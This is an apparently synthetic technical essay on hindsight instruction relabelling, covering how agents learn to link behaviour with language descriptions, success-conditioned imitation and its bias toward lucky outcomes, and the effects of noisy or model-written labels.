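# Hindsight instruction relabelling: learning to link behaviour and language, and whether the link can carry stated intentions

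## What is learned when behaviour is paired with descriptions?

Hindsight instruction relabelling is a way of training agents to follow instructions. The agent may be a character in a simulated world, a robot arm or a language model that operates a website. It tries to carry out an instruction and often fails. A person or a program then writes a sentence that fits what the agent did, and the agent trains on its own behaviour as if that sentence had been the instruction. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) gave the name to one algorithm, but the practice is broader. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) had described a version of it a few months earlier.

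*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example. An agent is told "Go to the blue flag" but ends up at the red flag. The walk is useless as a demonstration of that instruction, but if an observer correctly notes that the agent "went to the red flag", it becomes a correct demonstration of a different instruction, "Go to the red flag". A successful attempt can also hold an extra lesson of this kind, since an agent that reaches the blue flag may have passed a yellow one on the way.

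After many such pairs, the agent has acquired some grounding, a learned connection between words and the observations or actions they refer to. The same pairs can teach several different abilities, and an agent can have one of them without the others, so it is too vague to say that the agent now knows what the words mean.

### Trajectories, policies and goals

A trajectory is the record of one attempt: the first view of the field, the first step, the view after that step, and so on until the agent stops at the red flag. In symbols, τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T), where o_t is the observation at time t, a_t is the action and T is the number of steps. Many papers use s_t, for state, instead of o_t. The state is the complete condition of the environment, and an agent often sees only part of it.

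A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action given the current observation, π(a_t | o_t). A language-conditioned policy also takes a sentence g as input, π(a_t | o_t, g), so changing "blue" to "red" in g can change what the agent does. In robotics, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the input now usually consists of camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own body, and most recent models for handling objects output a short sequence of future actions at a time. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built from a model already trained on images and text.

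Reward is the number that scores an attempt. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, in which R(τ, g) is 1 if the trajectory τ completes the instruction g and 0 otherwise. Training is meant to raise the average of R over instructions and attempts. The reward is based on a goal predicate, a function f that returns 1 if a state or trajectory satisfies a sentence and 0 otherwise. For "Go to the red flag", the final state s is enough, so the predicate can be written f(s, g). Checking "Go past the yellow flag to the blue one" requires the whole trajectory, so the predicate is f(τ, g).

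Let g be the commanded instruction, "Go to the blue flag", and g′ the hindsight instruction, "Go to the red flag". Then f(τ, g) = 0 and f(τ, g′) = 1. Both expressions pair the same walk τ with a different instruction.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, include the predicate in their definition of a goal. They define a goal as a set of constraints on one or more states, which an agent holds as a compact representation, such as an encoded sentence, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. On this view, the words "go to the red flag" become a goal only when something inside or outside the agent can distinguish reaching the red flag from everything else.

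### Why a sentence is a harder goal than a position

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of crediting an agent with what it did reach in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, though their goals were not sentences. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their algorithm stores each attempt with the goal the agent was pursuing and again with a goal it reached, and trains on both. This works because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. In a test task where the agent had to flip n bits one at a time to match a target string, a standard learner solved the task for at most 13 bits, while the same learner with hindsight replay solved it for up to 50.

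Finding the substitute goal took no effort in that work. When a robot had to push a box, the goal was a point in space, and the predicate checked whether the box lay within a small distance ε of it. The substitute goal was wherever the box had ended up, which a program can read from the state with the map m(s) = s_box. By contrast, the coordinates of an agent and three flags don't contain a description such as "it went to the red flag".

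A single state satisfies many sentences. An agent standing at the red flag has also gone to "a flag" and to "a flag that is not blue". Chan and colleagues mention a game character that has reached "a blue torch" and, by the same step, "the largest blue object". Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* that whoever lifts a banana has also lifted something yellow. The choice between these sentences determines what the agent can learn. From a single walk labelled "go to the red flag", a learner cannot tell whether "red" refers to the flag's colour, its size or its place in the field. It needs other walks in which these properties vary separately. Sumers and colleagues made use of the fact that several descriptions fit the same behaviour. They had a model label one set of recorded attempts by object name or by colour,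 depending on the question they put to it, and so could teach either task from the same set.

The relation is just as loose in the other direction, since one sentence covers many states. "Go to the red flag" is satisfied whether the agent arrives from the north or the south, and whether or not it faces the flag. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, write Γ(c) for the set of all states that satisfy an instruction c. Their example is "build an L-like shape from red blocks", for which they draw four valid layouts, with the L in different places and orientations among irrelevant blue blocks. The states in such a set can lie far apart and look nothing alike on camera. Jiang and colleagues stress that they do not form a small ball around one target, unlike the goal states for the box, which lie within a tolerance ε of its target.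 Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describe the mapping from goal states to instructions in robotics as "∞-to-one".

Chan and colleagues think that using a camera image as the goal, instead of a sentence, wastes most of the information in the image, because many first-person views count as having walked up to an object and no selection of pixels represents all of them. *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (2020) instead has the agent turn an instruction into a sample of matching goal states. A policy that doesn't use language then tries to reach one of them. This separates learning language from learning to reach goals, but the agent still has to learn which states match an instruction.

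The boundary of Γ(c) is sometimes a matter of choice. For example, a block in the top-right corner of a grid may or may not count as "above" a block in the bottom-left corner. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "above" meant immediately above, and their agent had to learn that sense from examples. An agent trained this way therefore learns the usage of whoever supplied the examples, which may differ from other people's.

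Distances between positions can also be measured, so a reward can give partial credit to a robot that leaves the box two centimetres short. Jiang and colleagues note that partial credit is harder to give with sentences, because it is hard to define a meaningful distance between them. "Go to the red flag" and "Go to the blue flag" differ by one word, but an agent that follows the wrong one ends up in the wrong place. "Walk over to the azure pennant" means the same as "Go to the blue flag", though they share only the words "to the".

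There is still no formula for turning states into sentences. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, saw no obvious way to map visual states to instructions, and Xu and colleagues, seven years later, still describe the satisfied instruction as something one must infer from the robot's behaviour. In their example, a robot is instructed to put a green container in a bowl. In one attempt it puts the tape in the bowl instead. In another it only moves the green container towards the bowl, and the final image alone would not be enough to infer the satisfied instruction, because "moved towards" describes a change.

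Some attempts contain nothing worth describing. Any position can serve as a spatial goal, but an arm hovering over an empty patch of table has not carried out an instruction anyone would give. Röder and colleagues' system therefore writes a hindsight instruction only when the robot has interacted with the wrong object. Xu and colleagues let their describing model answer that nothing meaningful happened, because a model without that option will usually produce some instruction even when the robot moved by accident.

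The describer has one large advantage over the agent because the attempt is already over. Li and colleagues assume that relabelling is easier than the original task because the describer has the full record and need not predict how the environment will respond to an action. This seems plainly right for flags in a field. I expect the assumption to hold less often for a cluttered kitchen seen through one fixed camera, though still more often than not.

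### From sentence to behaviour, and from behaviour to sentence

The words "go to the red flag" can play three parts in such a system, and the literature has no settled names for them.

Descriptions can be an input that the agent acts on. The language-conditioned policy, or follower, maps a sentence and the current observation to an action, π(a | o, g). Its training data are trajectories paired with sentences. The simplest training method is imitation, which raises the probability of each recorded action given the sentence. For *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), untrained annotators watched short clips of a robot at play, with no set task, and said what instruction they would give the agent to get from the first frame to the last. Because they were asked for an instruction, annotators who saw the robot go to a red flag would write "go to the red flag"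 rather than "the robot went to the red flag". A follower can also learn from reward, which requires a goal predicate to score its attempts.

The same words can also be an output. A describer, or relabeller, maps a finished trajectory to a sentence that sums it up, p(g | τ). In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained a follower and a describer on the same human data, 7,189 paths through photographed buildings, each with three written instructions. The follower learned to produce the path from the words, and the describer learned to produce the words from the path. They call the describer a "speaker", which can be confusing because it describes a route that already exists, not what it is going to do. Cideron and colleagues trained their describer on the final states of the agent's own successes, paired with the instructions it had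 fulfilled, so it has no training data until the agent sometimes succeeds. Other describers need no training for this task. Chan and colleagues used a program with access to the game's internal state, and Xu and colleagues used a pretrained vision-language model.

A follower, which turns instructions into routes, and a describer, which turns routes into instructions, can be used to check each other. If all routes are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the best route for an instruction d is the one from which a describer would most probably have produced d. Fried and colleagues had their follower propose up to 40 routes r and chose the one with the highest value of P_S(d | r)^λ · P_F(r | d)^(1−λ), where P_S is the describer's probability, P_F is the follower's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The best weights were close to 1, so the describer's score was more useful than the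 follower's for choosing among the proposed routes. Both models had learned from the same human pairs, so acting on an instruction and recognising which route fits it are separate skills.

A goal predicate only judges sentences that someone else has supplied, so it is not a describer either. Bahdanau and colleagues trained one from instructions paired with finished layouts, with no record of how anyone had built them. They describe the predicate as learning what should be done and the policy as learning how to do it.

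Finally, the words can be an output that comes before the action. Suppose the command is "Visit every flag". A planner looks at the field and produces "Go to the red flag", which the follower then carries out. Jiang and colleagues write this planner as a high-level policy, π_h(g | s), whose actions are sentences. It learns from the reward for the whole task, such as arranging all the objects correctly, and a sentence is good if issuing it helps to earn that reward.

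Current robot planners often learn from descriptions of recorded behaviour. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the model predicts a subtask from the observation and the command, then takes that subtask as input to guide the movement. The training labels are annotations that describe what happens in each stretch of a recorded demonstration. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a vision-language model receives one frame of a recording and the list of skills for the entire episode. It then writes a first-person note that reports the completed skills in the past tense and announces the next one. Although the announcement reads like a plan, the model that wrote it was given the later skills in advance. A planner trained on such notes therefore learns to produce, before acting, the kind of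 sentence that a describer writes afterwards.

Colas and colleagues start from a psychological definition of a goal as a representation of a future object that the organism "is committed to approach or avoid". Their formal version includes the representation and a test of success, but leaves the commitment to the policy, whose behaviour the goal is supposed to influence. Whether the goal does influence behaviour depends on the policy and cannot be determined from the sentence describing the goal.

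How well can an agent learn the link between walks and sentences when the sentences may be wrong and even a correct one fits many walks? If the agent produces "I am going to the red flag" before taking a step and then goes there, the sentence was true. Can it also count as the agent's own statement of what it intends, when the agent learned to produce such sentences from somebody else's notes on completed walks?

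## How does relabelling turn a failed attempt into a lesson, and what does the agent learn from it?

Jiang and colleagues tested hindsight instruction relabelling on a simulated tabletop with five coloured balls. At each step the agent chooses a ball and pushes it in one of eight directions, so it has 40 actions. In a harder version it sees only a small image and chooses one of 100 squares on the table and a direction, so it has 800. Each instruction is a question about where two objects are relative to each other, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?" The agent has to push the balls around until the answer is yes.

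An untrained agent will seldom produce one particular arrangement, so rewarding only that arrangement gives it almost nothing to learn from. Relabelling also rewards it for whatever arrangement its push did produce.

### What one push adds to the training data

Two functions supply the language. The describer, Ω(s), returns sentences about a state s, and the goal predicate, Ψ(s, g), checks whether a sentence g is true of s. A person or a trained model could fill either role, but in these experiments both are programs that read exact positions from the simulator. The paper defines Ω(s) as containing sentences that describe s, but its pseudocode also draws false statements from Ω, so in practice Ψ determines which of Ω's sentences are true.

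Suppose the agent's instruction g is to get the red ball behind the blue one. Before the push, the program lists the statements that are false in the current state s_t. The agent pushes the red ball, which rolls too far and stops to the left of the purple ball, giving a new state s_{t+1}. The reward for the original instruction is r_t = Ψ(s_{t+1}, g) = 0. The program then rechecks its list and finds that only one statement has become true, the statement g′ that the red ball is to the left of the purple ball.

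The program now writes several entries into the replay buffer, a store of up to two million past steps from which the learner draws at random. One entry records the step as it happened, (s_t, a_t, g, 0, s_{t+1}). Another is the relabelled transition, (s_t, a_t, g′, 1, s_{t+1}), which keeps the push and its result but changes the instruction and sets the reward to 1. Up to four further entries give credit to pushes that prepared a later success. For each, the program finds a later moment in the same attempt when some statement became true, and stores the current push with that statement and a discounted reward. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a push three steps before the success gets a reward of about 0.73. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the correct discounted value, but found that it worked well enough.

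Relabelling uses the list of statements that were false before the push to credit only those that became true. Without the list, if the red ball had been to the left of the purple one all along, a nudge to the green ball would also end in a state where g′ holds, and the agent would learn that nudging green balls is a way to move red ones. The list prevents most errors of this kind.

The agent learns a function Q(s, a, g), which estimates the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s under instruction g and then acts as well as it can. Each stored step provides a target for that estimate, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g), where r is the step's reward under g, γ is the discount, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. This learning is off-policy, meaning the data can come from a policy other than the one being trained, so the agent can learn from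 the push even though it was following a different instruction at the time.

How well relabelling works depends on which moments of an attempt receive the new sentence. Röder and colleagues compared three choices on a simulated robot arm that was told to "reach the green cube" but touched the blue one. They attached "reach the blue cube" to random moments up to the touch, to the moments just before it, or to moments from the touch onwards. Labelling from the touch onwards did at least twice as well as labelling just before it, and labelling random earlier moments did worst. Each setting had only three runs, so the evidence is thin, but the gap is large.

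### Whether the words matter, or only the labels

Jiang and colleagues tested whether relabelling alone explains the agent's success, in which case any code for the goals would work as well as English. They gave other agents the same relabelled data with the sentences replaced. They started with 600 instructions, expanded them to more than 10,000 using paraphrases and synonyms, and counted how many instructions an agent completed in a 100-step episode.

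One replacement was a one-hot code, which gives every instruction its own number and so doesn't show when two instructions share a word. With few instructions, it did as well as language or better. It got worse as the researchers spread the same 600 instructions over as many as 12,000 codes, while the agent that read sentences improved as its set of sentences grew. A bag of words, which keeps the words but discards their order, learned faster at first but levelled off at about 8 instructions per episode, probably because "red ball left of blue ball" and "blue ball left of red ball" contain the same words.

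The most informative replacement for the sentences was a compressed code. Jiang and colleagues trained a network to compress each sentence into a list of numbers from which it could restore the sentence without error, so the code lost only the visible arrangement of words. They then split the instructions into training and test sets in two ways. The first split was random. In the second, "red" appeared in the first half of every test instruction but never in the first half of a training instruction.

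| Instructions completed per episode | Random split: training | Random split: test | "Red" split: training | "Red" split: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Compressed code | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Random actions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The agent that read sentences lost 60% of its performance when "red" appeared in an unfamiliar place, but it still completed about ten times as many instructions as the agent with the compressed code. The second agent had the same information in a less convenient form and learned much less from it. Some of the gap may come from a difference in training, since the sentence reader's language network trained together with the policy, while the compressed code came from a network trained only to restore sentences.

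Relabelling was necessary too, since the agent that read sentences did much worse without it. In the image version, relabelling alone was not enough, so Jiang and colleagues added a reward of 0.25 for moving any object and stored each such push with the object's name as its instruction, for instance "large rubber red ball".

Chan and colleagues found much the same with ACTRCE, which they had developed independently. Their agent had to walk to objects in rooms built with the engine of the video game Doom. With seven objects and one target, it succeeded 80% of the time whether instructions were given as sentences or one-hot codes. When the instruction joined two targets ("Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar"), it succeeded 97% of the time with sentences and 24% with one-hot codes. It also carried out 83% of joined instructions it had not seen in training. The same learner with sentences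 but no relabelling managed about 12%. These are averages over only two training runs, though differences of this size are unlikely to be noise. In the seven-object rooms, the agent learned about as well when only the first 1% of training frames were relabelled.

### Learning from reward, or simply copying

Both groups used relabelled pairs for reinforcement learning, in which the agent needs both failures and successes to estimate how good each action is. If the walk to the red flag is a correct demonstration of "go to the red flag", a simpler approach is for the agent to copy it.

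Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea that uses states instead of sentences as goals. The agent draws a goal, attempts it and records the attempt. For every pair of moments in the record, the algorithm treats the action taken at the earlier one as a correct way to reach the later state in the number of steps between them. An attempt of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples. The agent then trains by imitation on everything it has collected, without estimating values, and collects more.

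The method extends easily to language. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, place the imitation of robot play with written instructions in the same family, which they call outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning. ("Behavioural cloning" is the usual name for plain imitation of recorded actions.)

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent can become competent by imitating its own relabelled failures if the same action in the same state always has the same result and the data cover every action. Under those conditions, the policy that best fits the relabelled records also has the highest chance of reaching its goals. They give a weaker result for worlds that involve chance, a lower bound on performance with a penalty of 4T(T−1)α², where T is the length of an attempt and α measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. With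 50 steps and α at 0.1, the penalty is 98, while the success rate can't exceed 1, so the bound offers little reassurance about a policy that has changed noticeably.

### A safe route and a risky one

What does the copying agent learn when chance plays a part? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Among the recorded moments in state s after which the agent achieved g, the share in which it had chosen action a is

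P(a | s, g) = π_old(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here π_old(a | s) is how often the old policy chose a in s, P(g | s, a) is the chance that a leads to g, and P(g | s) is the overall chance of achieving g from s, which is the same for every action. A perfect imitator reproduces this share, so its new probability for each action is proportional to the old probability times the chance that the action works. As Eysenbach and colleagues point out, that chance is a Q-function, so the agent uses values it never had to estimate. But it uses them only to adjust its old probabilities, and does not switch straight to the best action.

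Suppose an agent reaches a fork on the way to a flag. The safe route always reaches the flag. The risky route reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a pit. The old policy picks each route half the time, so it succeeds on 3/4 of its walks.

Out of 100 walks, 50 take the safe route and arrive. The other 50 take the risky route, where 25 arrive and 25 fall. The describer writes "reach the flag" on the 75 walks that arrived, and all of these labels are true. Since 25 of the 75 took the risky route, the new policy takes it one time in three and succeeds with probability 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6. The agent can then collect new walks with this policy, always under the instruction to reach the flag, and relabel them. If it does, the safe and risky routes appear among the walks that arrive in the ratio 2/3 · 1 to 1/3 · 1/2, or four to one. The next policy therefore takes the risky route one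 time in five and succeeds on 9/10 of its walks.

This is an improvement, but a slow one, given that the first 100 walks contained enough evidence to avoid the risky route for good. The copying agent cannot use that evidence. Its lessons about the flag include the 25 risky walks that arrived but none of the falls, so the risky route appears always to succeed.

Critics of these methods describe this as confusing luck with skill. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) credits Paster and colleagues (2022), among others, with the warning that an agent trained this way may "count on luck". He explains that the new policy can imitate the actions of a successful attempt but can't re-create the luck that went with them. The agent at the fork can choose the risky route again, but it will still arrive only half the time.

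Russo also shows that with a single fixed goal, exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. He derives that the relative improvement at a single choice equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. At the fork, the rates are 1 and 1/2, the mean is 3/4 and the variance is 1/16, so the success rate rises by 1/9 of its value, from 3/4 to 5/6. When the actions' success rates are close, the improvement is very small. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and a round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

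Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under fairly mild conditions, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy tried. An action it never tried stays at probability zero. Convergence is slower when the options have similar success rates. At the fork, the odds in favour of the safe route double every round. In Russo's example, the odds in favour of the better option grow by 2% a round, so it takes about 110 rounds before the agent picks that option nine times out of ten.

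A more detailed description can make the problem worse. Suppose the risky route is also the shorter one, and the describer writes "reach the flag quickly" on the 25 walks that took it and arrived. Every label is again true. Told to reach the flag quickly, the new policy takes the risky route every time, because no safe walk had that label, and half of its walks end in the pit. Taking that route is right if speed is essential. But for a user who only preferred a quick walk, the success rate has dropped from 3/4 to 1/2. Russo finds the same pattern with numerical scores. He compares one steady option, with an average score of 0.9, with 99 erratic ones that average 0.5. Imitating only high-scoring attempts favours the steady option at first, but if the threshold is too high, only erratic options ever clear it.

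### The walks that ended in the pit

The agent can still learn from the 25 falls. The describer labels each one "fall into the pit", and the agent stores it as a successful demonstration of that instruction. All 25 happened on the risky route, so an agent told to fall into the pit will always take that route, which is the best choice for that instruction.

Storing lessons about undesirable outcomes can help the agent learn. In a grid world with coloured goal tiles and deadly lava, Chan and colleagues compared two describers. One gave positive labels only when the agent had reached a goal tile, while the other also wrote "reach red lava" when the agent had stepped into red lava. With six lava tiles on the grid, the agent trained with the second describer reached 80% success, compared with 63% for the other. In a further test, agents that first trained only on descriptions of undesirable outcomes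 later learned the desirable ones faster. This is probably because walking to lava and walking to a goal tile require the same control over one's steps, as Chan and colleagues also suggest. Eysenbach and colleagues report a compatible result from their own small grid: treating some outcomes as plain failures hurt when data were scarce and helped when data were plentiful.

Relabelling causes a problem when the agent is also told to fall into the pit. The agent imitates walks without regard to the instruction it was following, so walks made under "fall into the pit" that happen to reach the flag become demonstrations of reaching the flag. Suppose that from the second round on, half of the commands are for the flag and half for the pit, and the agent trains on each round's walks in turn. It takes the risky route one time in three on flag commands and every time on pit commands, so two in three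 of the pooled walks are risky. Multiplying each route's share of the walks by its chance of reaching the flag gives 1/3 · 1 for the safe route and 2/3 · 1/2 for the risky one. These are equal, so the agent returns to choosing each route half the time on flag commands, as it did at the start.

| Round of relabelling | Flag commands only: risky share | Success | Half the commands for the pit: risky share | Success at the flag |
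|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 17/18 | 3/5 | 7/10 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 33/34 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If this continues, the agent eventually takes the risky route almost every time, whatever the instruction. This happens even though every label is true, and more data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

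Eysenbach and colleagues proved in general that this can happen. They split each round of imitation into an averaging step, which mixes the behaviour from all instructions, and an improvement step, which reweights the mixture by each action's chance of success. The improvement step always helps, but the harm from averaging can outweigh the gain. Averaging does the most harm when different instructions call for different actions in the same places, and none when they lead the agent to separate places.

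On the simulated tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used, a corrected version of the algorithm did better by a median of only 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the tasks, the median gain rose to 149% where some actions dominated and 62% where some goals did. They suspect that the standard tests happen to be easy because their data are close to uniform. The skewed results are probably the better guide to real instructions, because people ask a household robot for some things daily and for others once a year.

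### Four repairs and what they cost

One fix is to describe only what the agent controls. If the describer writes "take the risky route" for all 50 risky walks, including the falls, the label no longer depends on luck. Anyone can then count that 25 of those 50 walks arrived, compared with all 50 on the safe route, and command the safe one. But the describer can't tell from a single successful walk whether the route or luck was responsible, so it needs many attempts from the same starting point or a model of how the world behaves. The labels also become less useful, because a user who wants the flag may not know that there are two routes, and somebody has to translate the wish into a route. If the same action always has the same result, there is no luck to remove and the fix doesn't help.

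Another option is to keep a reward signal, as Jiang and colleagues and Chan and colleagues did. A Q-learner that sees all 100 walks under "reach the flag", with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for falling, estimates the safe route at 1 and the risky one at 1/2, so after a single round it can choose the safe route every time. This works only if the falls stay in the buffer as failures to reach the flag. If relabelling left only successes under that instruction, both routes would again appear to succeed every time. Jiang and colleagues store every step with its original instruction and actual reward. Chan and colleagues also add examples in which a describer names a goal the agent did not reach and the reward is 0, and they found these negative examples necessary. Adding relabelled successes can still bias the estimates. If the 25 lucky walks enter the buffer a second time as relabelled successes,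 the estimate for the risky route rises from 1/2 to 50/75, or 2/3.

This approach requires a goal predicate that can judge whether any attempt, including a failed one, satisfies any given sentence. Jiang and colleagues got theirs from the simulator, but a robot in a kitchen would need another model to make these judgements, and that model would make errors. Estimating values is also less stable than imitation and more sensitive to its settings, which is why Ghosh and colleagues wanted to avoid it.

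Eysenbach and colleagues keep imitation but remove the averaging. Their agent learns a second policy by copying all its behaviour, regardless of the goal. Dividing the goal-following policy by this average one gives each action's chance of success, up to a constant, and the agent uses the result to reweight what it did under that instruction. In the second round at the fork, with half the commands for the pit, the ratios are 3/2 for the safe route and 3/4 for the risky one. Multiplying them by the previous flag-following policy's probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3, again gives odds of four to one and a success rate of 9/10. The correction therefore restores the slow, steady improvement of the single-goal case but does not speed it up. The proof that it always works requires the agent to discard walks that were much more or less likely under the new instruction than under the old one, which removes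 much of the extra data that made relabelling attractive. In their experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues kept all the walks, so the guarantee did not apply.

The last repair changes how the describer picks the label. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that would best explain a behaviour, and Eysenbach and colleagues cite two papers from 2020 that take this approach to relabelling with reward functions. The describer now looks for an instruction under which the agent's choices would have been sensible, rather than one that the walk happened to satisfy. Nobody who simply wanted the flag and knew both routes would take the risky one, so the lucky walks would no longer count as lessons in reaching the flag.

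This requires a way to score an attempt against every candidate instruction, which soon takes a lot of computation when the candidates are sentences. The score must also use the route's expected result, because scoring by the actual result would still give a lucky walk full marks for reaching the flag. That brings back the value estimates that imitation was meant to avoid. And if "reach the flag" and "fall into the pit" are the only candidates, "fall into the pit" best explains a risky walk, so even the 25 walks that ended at the flag get that label, which describes them falsely.

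## Who writes the descriptions, and how accurate must they be?

In the fork example, every label was true, but the copying agent still learned the wrong thing from some of them. In practice, some labels are also false. An annotator may type "blue" for "red", or a model may name the bowl in the background instead of the cup in the gripper. Experimental results seem to conflict on how much this matters. One agent kept 80% of its performance when about 94% of its labels contained an error, while another performed worse when its labels became more accurate.

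### People

Describing a walk takes less skill than producing one, so people are a good source of labels. Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, designed a training method in which a teacher describes the agent's attempts in whatever language they like. The teacher doesn't have to demonstrate the behaviour using the agent's own actions, which for a robot arm would mean learning to steer it. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a description gives the agent more information than a reward, which shows only whether it succeeded.

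People also describe behaviour that nobody planned to teach. The annotators in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* had no list of tasks to choose from, so their labels range from specific tasks to general movements. But 74.3% of the test instructions had appeared in the play data used for training, so much of the test measured how well the robot followed familiar instructions.

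How many descriptions does an agent need? Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, proved the first limits that hold for a finite number of them. In each round t, the agent gets an instruction x_t in a situation s_t and produces a response y_t, which can be a whole trajectory. The teacher then describes the response with a sentence drawn from the probabilities P(x | y_t, s_t). The agent never sees a reward, but it has a hidden score, P(x_t | y_t, s_t), the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the very instruction the agent had received. Regret is the total amount by which these scores fall short of the best possible ones:

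Reg(T) = Σ_t [ max_y P(x_t | y, s_t) − P(x_t | y_t, s_t) ].

Without further assumptions, regret grows with the number of possible responses, K. The proof uses a world with two sentences, A and B. The teacher describes every response but one with A half the time and B half the time. It describes the remaining response with A slightly more often, with probability 1/2 + √(K/T), where T is the number of rounds. With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, that probability is 60%. Telling a 60% chance from a 50% one takes roughly 100 tries, so testing all 100 responses takes about all 10,000 rounds. For any algorithm, there is a world of this kind in which regret has at least a 9% chance of reaching √(KT)/8, which is 125 in this example. A ten-step walk with four possible directions at each step has more than a million versions, too many for an agent to learn one by one.

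The agent can avoid this problem if a description of one walk also counts as evidence about others. Misra and colleagues assume that P(x | y, s) is the dot product f(x)·g(y, s) of two lists of d numbers, one for the sentence and one for the response in its situation. The agent already knows g and has to learn f. Two walks to the red flag can then have similar lists, so a label for one also helps the agent learn about the other. Their algorithm, LORIL, estimates f from the labels so far. It then picks the response with the highest estimated probability plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it also tries responses it knows little about. Its regret grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The regret depends on d but not on the number of responses. LORIL was also tested on a task where the agent had to select the image that an instruction described. The assumption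 did not hold there, but LORIL still had 4.8% less regret than the next best method.

This guarantee doesn't protect against a mistaken teacher, because the score depends on how the teacher habitually describes behaviour. If the teacher always calls the red flag "blue", the ideal agent goes to the red flag when told "blue". The score also favours the behaviour that the teacher typically describes with an instruction over other behaviour that fulfils it. If the teacher writes "go to a flag" only when glare hides the colour, the agent scores highest on that instruction by walking into the glare, although going to any flag would fulfil it.

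### A describer trained on the agent's own successes

Cideron and colleagues wanted to get labels without human annotators. Their agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with ten objects and sees the 7-by-7 area in front of it. Every object has a size, a shade, a colour and a type, and the agent has to fetch a particular one, such as "a tiny light blue ball". An attempt ends when the agent picks up any object or after 40 steps, and only the right object earns a reward.

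The HIGhER algorithm trains the describer on the agent's successes and uses it to relabel the failures from their final states. In the main experiment, the describer started relabelling after 1,000 successes, when it got about 18% of the instructions in a validation set right. After five million steps, it got 78% right. By then, the agent did nearly as well as one with a perfect describer, while the same learner without relabelling succeeded about 10% of the time.

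The describer and the agent improve each other, since better labels lead to more successes, which in turn lead to better labels. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time, relabelled failures fell from about 40% of the stored steps soon after relabelling began to 15% at the end, when real successes made up 60%, so the agent relied most on the labels when they were worst. Cideron and colleagues also tried starting the describer immediately or after 2,000 successes, and the final success rate stayed about the same.

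To see how an agent could benefit from such poor labels, the researchers ran a separate test. A program with access to the ground truth wrote the labels, and the researchers then corrupted them by swapping each attribute for another, such as blue for green, with a fixed probability. When that probability is 50%, only one label in 16 has all four attributes right, yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect labels. Even at a probability of 80%, it beat the learner without relabelling.

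The way relabelled attempts are scored affects how to read this result. The abstract describes them as receiving a positive reward, but in the pseudocode the environment's reward function scores them again under the new instruction. *ETHER* (Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) concludes that HIGhER still depends on a goal predicate that somebody has to supply. With such a predicate, a false label does little damage. If the agent picked up a blue ball and the label reads "fetch a green ball", the attempt enters the buffer with a reward of 0, as a correct example of failing to fetch a green ball.

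Denamganaï and colleagues tried to do without the predicate. Their simplest version runs the describer on every state of a failed attempt and gives a reward wherever it produces the same sentence as for the final state. This wrongly assumes that each state has only one correct sentence. After 200,000 observations, that agent succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 16.5% for a learner without relabelling. Adding examples of states in which no goal had been reached raised its success rate to 18.1% at best, a difference within the spread between runs.

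The full system, ETHER, adds a guessing game between two networks. A speaker receives an image and sends a message of up to ten symbols, and a listener picks the matching image from 32. The speaker also serves as the describer, and the listener as the goal predicate, since it judges whether a message fits an image. Both can train on images from failed attempts, so their training can begin before the agent succeeds. ETHER's agent succeeded 27.6% of the time.

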